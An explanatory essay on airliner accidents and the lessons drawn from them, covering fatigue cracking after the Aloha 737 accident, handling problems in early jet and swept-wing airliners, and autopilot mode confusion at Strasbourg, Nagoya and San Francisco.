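On 28 April 1988, ten years after the rule changed, about 18 feet of upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 as it levelled off at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people aboard. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, averaging about 24 minutes each.

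The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains how the joints in the skin failed. On the first 291 aircraft, Boeing overlapped neighbouring skin panels by about three inches and joined them with adhesive and three rows of rivets. The adhesive was supposed to carry the load from cabin pressure. It cured at room temperature, so workers had to keep it very cold until they used it. Condensation, poor surface preparation or early curing could spoil the bond, and some areas never bonded at all. Moisture then got into the joints, and corrosion pushed the panels further apart.

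Where the adhesive failed, the rivets had to carry the load. The countersinks for the rivet heads went through the full thickness of the upper skin and left a sharp edge that concentrated stress. Small cracks grew from many holes in the same row.

Boeing had designed reinforcing bands, called tear straps, to stop a long crack in the skin and turn it sideways, so that a flap of skin would open and let the pressure out gently. According to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, the damage should have stayed under two frame spacings, or about 40 inches, but the hole over Maui was more than five times as long.

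A strap can stop one crack if the skin beyond it is sound. On this aircraft the next rivet holes probably had cracks of their own, so the fracture could run from one to the next. Engineers call such cracking multiple site damage, or widespread fatigue damage once the structure can no longer carry its required load. The NTSB concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, that many small cracks had quickly joined up. It could not rule out that tear straps had also separated from the skin. The section where the failure began was lost at sea, so the board had to reason from the rest of the aircraft and from others in Aloha's fleet.

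The FAA had extended damage tolerance to older designs through a programme of extra inspections, due to cover the 737 by November 1985, and this should have helped. But the programme left out damage that would be obvious without a special search. Engineers put damage to the thin fuselage skin in that category because they still relied on the old fail-safe assumption that the skin would flap open safely, which several tests and the fleet's history had seemed to support. The sociologist John Downer later used the accident in a broader argument about what tests can prove.

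### Whether age and poor maintenance were to blame

Both aircraft were old, and it is fair to ask whether these were failures of technology. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Aloha accident as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage, which supports that doubt.

That programme had many flaws. Aloha's aircraft made about one and a half times as many flights between their heaviest inspections as Boeing had intended. Aloha carried out these inspections every 15,000 flight hours, when Boeing recommended 20,000, but its flights were so short that its aircraft made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed, and cabin wear depends on the number of flights. The airline also split the inspection into 52 packages and did some of them overnight on aircraft that had to fly the next morning. The inspector who found cracks in another joint of the accident aircraft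 had received two hours of formal training in the relevant methods.

The Lusaka accident is harder to explain this way. Dan-Air had followed an approved schedule, and about 6,750 of the 7,200 flights during which the crack grew took place before the aircraft joined the British register. Wilkinson found faults in Dan-Air's inspection instructions but thought they probably did not contribute directly to the accident, since even Boeing's recommended check would have missed the crack. Distorted fasteners might have been a warning, but fasteners often need attention, and only someone who knew how the whole structure carried its load would have understood that these mattered. The crack grew as the aircraft aged, but the steel skin and the faulty analysis of the third chord dated from the original design.

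The Aloha accident was a mixture of both. Boeing had stopped using the cold-cured joint in new aircraft in 1972, and the NTSB listed the lack of a complete repair for existing aircraft as a contributing cause. It also blamed the FAA, which in 1987 had ordered inspections of only two of the joints Boeing wanted checked, not including the one that failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reported that one board member dissented from the finding on blame because he thought the whole airline system had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft.

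Still, the maintenance failures had warning signs. Aloha knew that its joints were cracking and had already found a 7.5-inch crack in the same joint on another 737. A passenger noticed a crack while boarding the accident flight but did not tell the crew. The surprise was that the cracks could get past the tear straps.

The objection is stronger for the Japan Airlines 747 that crashed in 1985, killing 520 people. According to the FAA, a faulty repair to the plane's rear pressure bulkhead led to undetected fatigue cracking and defeated the fail-safe design.

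### A limit for the whole aircraft

After Aloha, the NTSB asked for fatigue tests covering at least twice an airliner's expected economic life. The FAA later required manufacturers to show, with full-scale test evidence, that widespread fatigue damage would not occur in a new design within its design service goal, the period of use it was designed for.

The FAA extended the principle to existing aircraft in November 2010, with the final rule *Aging Airplane Program* (2010). Manufacturers had to set a limit of validity, the number of flights or flight hours for which they could show that the structure would stay free of widespread fatigue damage. The rule covers airliners above 75,000 pounds, of which 4,198 were in the United States, according to AviationPros' *FAA Adopts “Comprehensive Solution” to Widespread Fatigue on Aging Aircraft* (2010). Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Finalizes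 Rule to Prevent Fatigue on Aging Aircraft* (2010) reports that airlines had between 30 and 72 months to add the limits to their maintenance programmes, so the last deadlines passed around 2017. The FAA still maintains its guidance, *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), and made editorial changes to it in July 2026.

An airline may not fly an aircraft past its limit unless the FAA approves an extension. According to AIN's *FAA issues final transport category fatigue rule* (2010), anyone can apply for one, not just the manufacturer. So the aircraft as a whole has a retirement age again, in addition to spare load paths and inspections, although supporters of fail-safe design had hoped to avoid one.

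It also makes airlines depend once more on how well a test specimen represents the aircraft in service. Yiu and colleagues described a small recent example in which several skin panels on a business jet's flap buckled early in the fatigue test, although the static tests had shown no buckling below 70% of the limit load, the highest load expected in service. The panels buckled when the wing was bending strongly and the air pressure on the flap was fairly low, a combination the static tests had not covered. No cracks followed, but the engineers had to recalculate the loads before they could continue.

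## Handling surprises in the first jet and swept-wing airliners

A jet could also crash with its structure sound and its engines running normally. Many pilots of the first jet airliners had learned on piston-engined aircraft, and some of what they had learned no longer applied. A propeller blows air back over the wing, so opening the throttles adds lift almost at once. Jet pilots lost this benefit. With swept wings, they often also lost the shaking that usually warns pilots before a straight wing stalls.

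Investigators blamed the crew for several of the accidents that followed. Investigators can be right about a crew's mistake and still overlook a new failure mode if the aircraft made that mistake easy to commit or hard to notice.

### Stalling on the runway

After dark on 26 October 1952, the BOAC Comet G-ALYZ began its take-off from Rome in rain, with 43 people aboard. Visibility was about five miles, but the captain, Harry Foote, could see no horizon. He lifted the nose wheel at 75 to 80 knots and pulled the aircraft off the ground at 112. The left wing dropped, the aircraft shuddered, and it sank back on to the runway. Foote thought the engines had lost thrust and closed the throttles, but there was too little runway left to stop. The Comet lost its undercarriage on a mound of earth and slid about 270 yards. Fuel spilled but did not catch fire, and two passengers were slightly injured.

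The engines had given full power. Foote had raised the nose too far, according to the summary in the Australian Department of Civil Aviation's *Aviation Safety Digest No 1* (1953). An aircraft on the runway moves horizontally, so raising the nose by one degree increases the wing's angle of attack by one degree. De Havilland's tests showed that a Comet accelerated and climbed away well with its fuselage at 6 degrees. At 9 degrees, part of the wing stalled and the extra drag noticeably reduced its acceleration. The bumper under the tail didn't touch the runway until about 11.5 degrees, so a pilot could stall the wing before the bumper touched. Foote's aircraft left bumper marks along the last 650 yards of the runway.

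A second Comet crashed in a similar way at Karachi on 3 March 1953. Canadian Pacific Air Lines was taking delivery of the aircraft, and the crew began a night take-off at the maximum permitted weight. Witnesses saw the nose unusually high for almost the whole run, and the tail bumper again marked the runway. The pilot lowered the nose near the end of the run, and the Comet was about to lift off when its undercarriage hit a culvert beyond the fence. It fell into a dry canal and burned, killing all 11 people aboard. Aviation Safety Network's *Runway excursion Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1A CF-CUN* calls it the first fatal accident to a passenger jetliner. Neither pilot had taken off in a Comet at night before or flown one heavily loaded.

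De Havilland then fitted the wing with a drooped leading edge, according to Australian Aviation's *De Havilland Comet Part II*. The company had tried movable leading-edge slats on the prototype but removed them because they were complicated and hardly changed the stalling speed. BOAC also changed its procedure, telling crews to allow an extra 1,000 feet of runway and to keep the nose wheels on the ground until they reached V2, the minimum safe speed for the initial climb.

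### What the verdict on the Rome captain explains

The official finding on Rome was that Foote had made an error of judgement in not noticing how high the nose was. Good evidence supports this finding. BOAC's training manual already warned pilots that raising the nose too high would spoil the acceleration, and Foote did not look at the airspeed indicator when he felt the aircraft was not gaining speed. Other crews had taken off in Comets without trouble for months.

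Peter Duffey, a Comet first officer who had helped fly the same aircraft out from Britain, disputed the verdict nearly seventy years later in Flight Safety Australia's *Reprise*. His case rests on the following:

- The artificial horizon, the instrument that shows whether the nose is up or down, had no pitch markings, and pilots lost sight of the real horizon when they raised the nose.
- A spring supplied the resistance in the controls, about 20 pounds at any speed, so the pilot could not feel how strongly a movement would act on the aircraft.
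- The wing produced extra drag when the nose was high.

Duffey also thought that de Havilland's test pilot, John Cunningham, should have found the problem. Duffey was not neutral, since he knew Foote and felt that the verdict had ruined a good pilot's reputation. But officials with no such loyalty raised much the same doubt when they commented on Karachi in the Department of Civil Aviation's *Aviation Safety Digest No 2* (1953). They asked whether the Comet let pilots reach a dangerous attitude too easily. They pointed out that military jets could take off with the nose high because they had spare thrust, which the Comet lacked. They suggested an instrument to warn of the critical angle and better training for controls that gave no natural feel.

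The finding of pilot error describes what Foote did but only weakly explains why. BOAC moved him from jets to a piston-engined freighter, which could not stop other pilots from making the same mistake. Four months later another crew made it, although Cunningham had briefed their captain on the Rome accident. Duffey's explanation accounts for why the mistake recurred and why both accidents happened at night, when pilots had only the unmarked instrument to judge how high the nose was. The crews still mattered. The Karachi inquiry counted the captain's inexperience and his decision to take off at night with a full load as contributory causes, and a careful pilot could avoid the stall by following the recommended technique.

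It is less clear how much de Havilland knew beforehand. The Department of Civil Aviation gives no date for the tests at 6 and 9 degrees, so they may have come after the accident. BOAC's warning about acceleration suggests somebody already understood part of the danger, but perhaps not how little room for error the pilot had. Duffey says manufacturers have since had to show in certification tests that an airliner can still take off if the pilot raises the nose too far.

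### The Boeing 727 and its slow engines

Boeing designed the three-engined 727, which entered service in February 1964, for shorter runways than the 707 or DC-8 needed. Its elaborate wing flaps let it fly slowly but produced a lot of drag. With the flaps down and little engine power, it could descend very fast, and the descent could steepen quickly. The engines then took several seconds to produce enough thrust to slow the descent. The rules of the time allowed a jet engine up to eight seconds to go from idle to take-off power.

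On 11 November 1965, United Airlines Flight 227 approached Salt Lake City in darkness with 91 people aboard and the first officer flying. According to the FAA's *Boeing Model 727-22*, a later study of the accident, the approach began far too high, with the engines at idle. The aircraft passed the radio beacon on the approach more than 2,000 feet above the normal path, then descended at about 2,300 feet per minute instead of the normal rate of about 800.

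Between 90 and 120 seconds before impact, the first officer tried to add power, but the captain stopped him, saying "not yet". The captain pushed the throttles fully forward no more than 15 seconds before impact. The 727 hit the ground 335 feet short of the runway and its main undercarriage broke off. That ruptured the fuel lines and started a fire that killed 43 passengers.

At 2,300 feet per minute an aircraft loses about 300 feet in eight seconds, compared with a little over 100 feet on a normal approach. Even after the engines reach full power, slowing the descent takes more time. The FAA concluded that 15 seconds was not enough time. At the same descent rate, however, the aircraft would have been roughly 3,500 feet or more above the ground when the first officer first reached for the throttles, high enough for the engines to respond.

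The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which investigated US airline accidents before the NTSB, blamed the captain alone. His record supported this. United had ended his jet training in 1961 for unsatisfactory performance, and after he resumed it, examiners noted that he tended to fly approaches too high and add power late. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Boeing 727-22 in Salt Lake City*, he had 17,743 flying hours but only 334 on the 727. The first officer had only 84 hours on the type but recognised that they needed more power.

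The case against the aircraft and the training is narrower than Duffey's case about the Comet. The FAA says the industry understood the 727's high descent rates well, but that they could surprise pilots new to the aircraft. It lists inadequate training for pilots moving from piston aircraft to jets among the safety issues that contributed to the accident, and notes that airlines did not yet teach crews to challenge a captain. These factors help explain why a bad approach was so hard to correct in its last seconds and why the first officer gave way. They don't explain why the captain left the power at idle for so long, and on that point the Board's verdict is convincing.

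The fire is harder to blame on the captain, although he and the first officer left the cockpit without shutting down the engines, so the fuel pumps kept running. The CAB thought everyone aboard could have survived the impact. Within three weeks it asked the FAA to reroute the 727's fuel lines and separate them from the electrical leads. The FAA then required flexible fuel lines, which could stretch and bend in a crash without leaking.

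### Which 727 crashes involved sink rate

Four 727s crashed on approach in less than six months, beginning in August 1965, and many people suspected the aircraft itself. *Accident Details*, an online listing, still repeats the popular view that high sink rates caused all four.

The official findings show a clear sink-rate accident only at Salt Lake City, where the Board attributed the crash directly to a descent rate that the captain had not corrected in time. In the Cincinnati crash, which killed 58 people, the Board found that the pilot had descended too fast and had probably paid too little attention to his altimeter, according to Time. The magazine reported that there was still no ruling on the crashes near Chicago and Tokyo.

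In the Cincinnati case the CAB also declared that the 727 had "no design deficiencies or unsatisfactory operating characteristics". This was defensible as a judgement on how the aircraft flew, since the 727 did what its designers intended and most crews landed it safely. It is harder to reconcile with the fact that the Board had asked the FAA to reroute the aircraft's fuel lines after the Salt Lake City crash.

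### Deep stall

The BAC One-Eleven, Boeing 727 and Douglas DC-9 had swept wings, engines at the rear of the fuselage and a T-tail, with the horizontal stabiliser on top of the fin. This position left space for the engines and let designers make the stabiliser smaller, but it also meant that the wake of a stalled wing could reach the stabiliser.

On 22 October 1963, a One-Eleven prototype with 81 flying hours was making stall tests with its centre of gravity in different positions. On the fifth stall, at about 16,000 feet, the aircraft entered a stable stall and the crew could not recover. It fell almost level, with very little forward speed, and all seven people aboard died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident BAC One-Eleven 200AB G-ASHG*.

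Flying's *Deep Stall Aerodynamics* explains how such a stall can lock itself in:

1. A swept wing tends to stall first at its tips. These lie further back than the rest of the wing, so the remaining lift acts further forward and pushes the nose up.
2. The higher nose increases the angle of attack, which deepens the stall.
3. The slow, turbulent air behind the wing and engines reaches the tail and robs the elevators of most of their effect. The pilot pushes the controls forward, but the nose does not come down.

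The swept wing also gives little natural warning of a stall. On many light aircraft, turbulent air from the stalled inner wing shakes the tail and alerts the pilot. When a swept wing stalls first at the tips, the turbulent air can miss the tail.

Test pilots had encountered deep stall about ten years earlier in the Gloster Javelin, a British delta-wing fighter, but engineers still had no reliable theory of its causes when they designed the One-Eleven. The stall tests did at least expose the problem before the aircraft carried any airline passengers.

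After the crash, British Aircraft Corporation gave the One-Eleven a stick pusher, which forces the control column forward if an angle-of-attack sensor shows that the wing is dangerously close to stalling. Many airliners also have a stick shaker, which vibrates the column earlier as a warning. These devices keep the aircraft away from the stall but leave its aerodynamics largely unchanged, so a deep stall is still possible if they fail or a crew overrides them. *Flying* mentions a Canadair regional jet lost in testing in 1993 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 that fell from 33,000 feet in 210 seconds in 2006.

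### Dutch roll and upsets in turbulence

Swept wings also make an aircraft more prone to Dutch roll, an oscillation that combines rolling, yawing and sideslipping. If the nose swings left, the right wing meets the air more squarely and gains lift, so the aircraft rolls left. The fin then swings the nose back past the centre, and the sequence repeats to the right. Many jets have a yaw damper, which moves the rudder automatically to suppress the motion before it grows.

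By 1962 American inspectors were testing captains on Dutch roll. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1965) on a Boeing 720B, a close relative of the 707, records that the captain's check flight included it and that he received the lowest passing grade. The accident itself involved a different problem, a violent loss of control in pitch.

Northwest Airlines Flight 705 left Miami on 12 February 1963 among thunderstorms. About twelve minutes after take-off, the Boeing 720B began to climb at up to 9,000 feet per minute, around three and a half times its normal rate, while its speed fell from 270 to 215 knots. The nose then dropped, and the aircraft dived past the vertical and broke up below 10,000 feet, killing all 43 people aboard. The break-up came about 45 seconds after the climb began.

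Gusts alone could not explain the flight recorder's traces. Boeing's simulations showed that someone must have moved the stabiliser trim to full nose-down and held the elevator fully down for about eight seconds. The Board thought the captain had probably seen the nose rise and the speed fall, feared a stall, and pushed the control column hard forward. The push produced nearly −3 g, which threw the crew upward against their belts with almost three times their normal weight.

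A pilot normally has to push harder to move the elevator further down. NASA tested a full-size half-tail in a wind tunnel and found that, on the 720B, this force stopped increasing at about 10 degrees of elevator and then fell. At full deflection the pilot needed only about 30 pounds, half of it to overcome a centring spring. Small differences between aircraft could reduce the force further. Narrowing one gap in the elevator's balancing mechanism by 0.05 inches reduced it by 7.5 pounds, and misadjusting a tab by one degree reduced it by 8, so together they could cancel the roughly 15 pounds that did not come from the spring.

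The wind-tunnel results showed lighter forces but no reversal. The Board still inferred that on Flight 705 the force had disappeared or reversed, so that the elevator stayed down after the pilot had lost his grip. It found no other plausible reason for him to hold full nose-down control for so long. Northwest, in a study with the research institute Battelle, argued that ice had jammed the elevator first. The Board rejected this because the air temperature, adjusted for the aircraft's speed, had been above 40°F throughout the flight.

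By the time the pilot had his hands back on the controls, the loads on the elevator had stalled the trim motor. Boeing calculated that he could still have recovered from a near-vertical dive at 14,200 feet and 320 knots, but only by pulling at once with a force of 185 pounds, rising to 320 pounds. The recovery would have taken about half a minute. The Board thought it unreasonable to blame the crew for failing to recover.

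The Board gave the probable cause as an unfavourable interaction between severe vertical draughts and large control movements. This finding is more useful than the one on Rome because engineers and training departments can act on it. The Board also had much more information than the Rome investigators, including a flight recorder and more than two years of research by NASA and Boeing.

### Flying attitude instead of speed

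The most useful part of that research tested how pilots should fly through a storm. In NASA's simulator, a jet with nobody touching the controls could pass through the worst storm record available without dangerous loads or large changes in speed, although its nose pitched up and down a good deal. With a pilot flying, the result depended on technique. When NASA told pilots to ignore the attitude display and concentrate on holding their speed, large oscillations always followed. In a few piloted trials, the oscillations grew until the aircraft went out of control.

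Before the accident, Northwest's turbulence procedure was a chart of recommended speeds, which was typical of the industry. A fellow pilot described the captain of Flight 705 as very conscious of speed in turbulence. Nobody can tell whether this mattered, but the simulator trials suggest that a conscientious pilot could have made the situation worse by chasing the recommended speed.

Other jets had similar accidents and near-accidents during the investigation. According to the FAA's *Boeing 720B*, people called them "jet upsets" because they seemed peculiar to the new swept-wing airliners. The Board found that turbulence and large elevator and stabiliser movements recurred in the cases that crews survived to describe.

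The FAA and Boeing considered changing the 720B's elevator but decided against it. The FAA explained in its reply that one modification would have made the tab linkage too complex and the other worsened the control forces in more important conditions. It relied instead on better attitude indicators, clearer displays of the trim setting and better techniques for flying in turbulence. The elevator forces that had probably trapped the crew therefore remained, and pilots had to avoid the conditions that made those forces dangerous.

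### How training changed

Airlines began to teach the new technique before the CAB had finished its report. Soderlind (1963) described it for Northwest's crews in *Jet Turbulence Penetration*. The bulletin also went to pilots still flying propeller aircraft, because many of them would later move to jets. Northwest had previously taught new 720B captains to recover from unusual attitudes of no more than 10 degrees of pitch and 45 degrees of bank. They practised this once, during initial training, and never in a simulator.

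After the Salt Lake City accident, the FAA ordered its inspectors to review airlines' procedures and training. Jet captains now had to see for themselves what a high descent rate on approach looked like and how hard it was to stop. They also had to make more landings before qualifying on their first jet, and to build up flying time before they could let a co-pilot take off or land. Instructors put more emphasis on the artificial horizon. The CAB wanted to go further and asked airlines to assess a captain's judgement and prudence as well as his technical skill. In 1975, partly because of this accident, the FAA also made compulsory ground proximity warning systems, which warn the crew when the aircraft is descending too fast near the ground.

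Training for upsets took much longer to develop. An industry group released a common training aid only in 1998, 35 years after Flight 705, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Airplane Upset Recovery Training Aid* (2008) added material on high altitudes. Simulators were another obstacle, because they did not reproduce a full stall well enough for pilots to practise recovering from one. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* (2016), the United States settled in March 2016 how operators must modify their simulators for airline pilots' full-stall recovery training.

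## Mode confusion in automated cockpits

By the 1980s airline pilots spent much of a flight instructing an autopilot instead of moving the controls themselves. In some of the accidents that followed, the aircraft was sound and its automation worked as designed, but the crew misunderstood what the automation was doing or would do next.

An autopilot has several modes. In one it holds an altitude, in another it descends at a chosen rate, and in a third it follows a chosen angle. Mode confusion occurs when the crew believes the automation is in a different mode from the one it is in. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, describes the resulting mistake as an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the device is in another. The mistake requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in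 different modes, so neither "pilot error" nor "machine failure" describes it well.

Modes can also change without anyone pressing a button. When an autopilot descending to a selected height reaches it, it switches to holding that height. On the Boeing 737-300, if the pilot selects a climb rate so high that the speed leaves its target range, the autopilot switches from holding that rate to a mode that protects the speed. Both changes are sensible, but the crew has to notice them, usually from a few letters at the top of a display.

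Most of these modes belong to the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system, a computer that stores the route and calculates climbs and descents. All three came before fly-by-wire, a separate layer between them and the control surfaces, and work without it. The A320 of 1988 combined these systems with fly-by-wire, and people have often blamed fly-by-wire for accidents that began in the autopilot.

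### The same digits at Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 with 96 people aboard was approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. The captain had noted that the final descent required an angle of 3.3 degrees. Eleven nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon, the aircraft began to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. About 45 seconds later it hit a wooded mountain, and 87 people died.

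The autopilot panel had one knob and one display window for both the angle and the rate of descent, and a button switched between them. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as −33, because the window left out the last two zeros.

The descent rate that an angle produces depends on the speed over the ground. One knot is 101.3 feet per minute, so

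descent rate = ground speed in knots × 101.3 × tan(angle)

At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is about 820 feet per minute. The University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* puts the normal rate at 800. The aircraft descended at about four times that rate, which at 140 knots would be a 13-degree slope. It struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, whereas a normal descent would have brought it over at about 4,300 feet.

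About 15 seconds before impact, the captain said they needed to watch the descent. An automatic voice then announced that the plane was 200 feet above the ground, which left less than four seconds at that rate of descent.

Nobody has proved that the pilots set the right digits in the wrong mode. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), as summarised by the FAA, calls it "quite probable" that the crew misunderstood the vertical mode or set the wrong value, and calls a fault in the panel "very improbable". In September 1992 another A320's panel did display one value and pass a different one to the autopilot, but the commission judged in *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, a chapter of the same report, that this was very unlikely to have happened in the January accident.

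### How much the panel explains

There were other reasons why nobody stopped the descent. The captain had flown the A320 for only 162 hours. He and the first officer had met for the first time that day and hardly communicated. They left out required callouts and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, although about 95% of the airliners required to have one under international standards did. Air Inter had tried early versions in the 1970s and rejected them because of false alarms. It had begun buying improved versions but had not yet fitted any to its A320s.

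The Commission of Investigation accepted that the crew had checked each other poorly. It expected other crews to do the same sometimes, however well airlines trained them, and concluded that the panel made a catastrophic mix-up too easy.

A simulator experiment supports the commission. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), 12 working airline pilots flew approaches using the angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched to vertical speed mode. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate until the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. The result shows that competent pilots can miss the consequences of a wrong mode even while watching an approach. The sample was small and an experimenter made the switch, so the result does not measure how often crews select the wrong mode themselves.

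Regulators had foreseen part of the problem. A special condition for the A320 required the cockpit to indicate the active mode by more than the position of a button. The A320 met this requirement by displaying the mode beside the digits and on the pilots' main screens. But the commission found that pilots had to look directly at the small letters and then decode them, and that a pilot who only glanced at the display could misunderstand which mode was active.

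### Idle thrust at Bangalore and Habsheim

On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 hit a golf course short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people aboard. During the approach it had entered a mode called idle/open descent, in which the engines stay at idle and the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering the nose. This works well at high altitude. Close to the runway, a pilot who raises the nose to stay on the approach path loses speed, and in this mode the autothrottle does not add power to restore it. The speed fell to about 106 knots, roughly 26 knots below the target.

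The Indian court of inquiry could not establish why the mode had engaged. One explanation is that a pilot meant to select a descent of 700 feet per minute but turned the neighbouring altitude knob to 700 feet instead. The pilots did not notice the mode change at first, but the court found that they knew the mode was engaged before the crash and still did not push the throttles forward in time. Mode confusion therefore explains less of the last few seconds than popular accounts suggest.

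The A320's first fatal accident, at Habsheim in France on 26 June 1988, fits the description even less well. During a display flight with passengers, the crew flew past at about 30 feet instead of the planned 100, slowly and with the engines at idle, and hit trees beyond the runway. Three of the 136 people aboard died. The official inquiry blamed the low height, low speed and late application of power, which would explain the crash without any confusion about a mode. Envelope protection kept the wing from stalling, but it could not give the aircraft the energy to climb over the trees. The captain, Michel Asseline, said the engines had responded too slowly, and his supporters alleged that someone had tampered with the flight recorders. French courts convicted Asseline.

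### Crew against autopilot at Nagoya

The Airbus A300-600R was not a fly-by-wire aircraft. On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines A300-600R was approaching Nagoya, Japan, at night, with the first officer flying by hand. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* reconstructs what happened:

1. At about 1,000 feet the first officer accidentally pressed a lever on the throttles that selects go-around mode, which is for abandoning an approach and climbing away. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above the approach path.
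2. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the path. He also engaged the autopilot, which went into go-around mode too.
3. His push moved the elevators nose-down. The autopilot, set to climb, tilted the stabiliser nose-up from 5.3 degrees to about 12.3, its limit. The two largely cancelled out, so the aircraft's path gave little sign of how far out of trim it was.
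4. The autopilot disconnected, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the speed fell, an automatic function against stalling increased the thrust. The engines hung below the wing, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further.
5. The captain took over, could not hold the nose down and tried to go around. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

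The stabiliser had about three times the area of the elevators, so the pilots could not overcome it by pushing harder. In most modes a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot, but Airbus had made an exception for landing and go-around. In those modes the pilot could override the elevators if the autopilot malfunctioned, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. The designers assumed that no pilot would push against the autopilot for long.

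A sound normally warned pilots that the stabiliser was moving, but not while the autopilot was flying the approach. The trim wheels and indicators were outside the pilots' view when they looked ahead, and were hard to read in a dark cockpit.

The captain had recognised the mode, but the crew did not know how to leave it or what pushing against it would do to the stabiliser. The manual warned of this danger, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found the manual's descriptions unclear in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996). The commission listed twelve factors, including poor coordination between the pilots and a software modification that China Airlines had postponed. Airbus had issued the modification in June 1993, after earlier incidents, but only as a recommendation.

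### What experienced pilots did not know

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial control rooms. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave them the parts that could not be automated. The operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly over long periods, and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, yet the operator gets less practice than before. Bainbridge concluded that highly reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

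Her argument fits the crew at Nagoya, who had to deal with a rarely used function under pressure. It explains Strasbourg less well, because setting up a descent is routine and the crew probably made their error when giving the instruction, before there was anything to take over.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300, which has conventional controls, to find out what they understood about its automation (Sarter and Woods 1993, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots, and 135 replied. Automatic vertical navigation caused the most trouble. In one case the crew had levelled off lower than planned without updating the computer, and the aircraft did not start down at the expected point. It later descended at 6,000 feet per minute to catch up. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes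 that the pilots had not commanded, and 54 concerned data entry. Three slightly different software versions were in service, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another.

Only about 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been the most willing. The survey is therefore better evidence of the kinds of confusion than of how common they are. Sarter and Woods followed it with an experiment in which 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced on the 737-300, flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, but unusual situations were much harder:

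- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots.** Sixteen of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which would have pushed the throttles forward again. One of the four who remembered did not know why it mattered.
- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** Only three pilots knew all three ways of doing it, and seven knew none.
- **Losing the radio signal for the descent path.** Some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indication had vanished.

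The figures show that normal flying gave pilots little chance to discover the gaps in their knowledge. They are not error rates for ordinary flights, because the experimenters chose these situations expecting trouble.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, tested pilots in a full A320 simulation. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more situations in which a pilot could intervene late or not at all. They suggested that the A320's automation did more on its own and had more closely linked functions. This is the best evidence here that the newer aircraft made part of the problem worse, though it concerns the automation as a whole, not fly-by-wire specifically.

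### Two reviews and Asiana 214

In 1994 the FAA set up a team with European regulators and academics to examine how crews worked with automation in all airliners of the time. The team's 1996 report covered design, training, operations and regulation together. The problems the FAA lists include autopilots that could put an aircraft badly out of trim or at a dangerous speed, and manuals that did not explain the autopilots' limits well enough.

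A second group began work in 2006 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008), and the FAA published its review in 2013. According to Avi-Go's online summary, *Automation Surprise*, the review found wrong mode selection in 27% of the accidents examined and manual flying errors in 60%. These figures are second-hand, and the categories can overlap. If the figures are right, mode errors were common but manual flying errors were more common, so simply telling pilots to switch the automation off would not be safe.

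The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 on 6 July 2013 showed that mode confusion was still a problem. The Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying, who was new to the 777, selected a mode that takes the aircraft to a preset altitude. That altitude was 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to HOLD mode, in which it leaves the throttles where the pilot has put them.

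The pilot expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. Instead the speed fell to about 103 knots against a target of 137, and the aircraft hit the sea wall before the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

The NTSB listed the crew's mishandling of the descent as the first cause, and also blamed them for not watching the speed and for going around too late. But it named the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing causes. An FAA test pilot had already criticised the same autothrottle behaviour during certification of the Boeing 787. Although the 777 is fly-by-wire, the crew again misunderstood the autothrottle. The accident closely resembles the one at Bangalore 23 years earlier, where the crew of an aircraft from a different manufacturer also let the speed fall with the engines at idle.

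### Changing the machine or the training

| Accident | Display or logic | Training, procedures or manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Airbus added the two missing zeros, so the window shows −3300 | French authorities warned airlines about confusing the modes and asked them to check crew procedures |
| Nagoya | A push of more than 15 kg disconnects the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet | Regulators ordered new flight-manual text; China Airlines retrained and rechecked its pilots |
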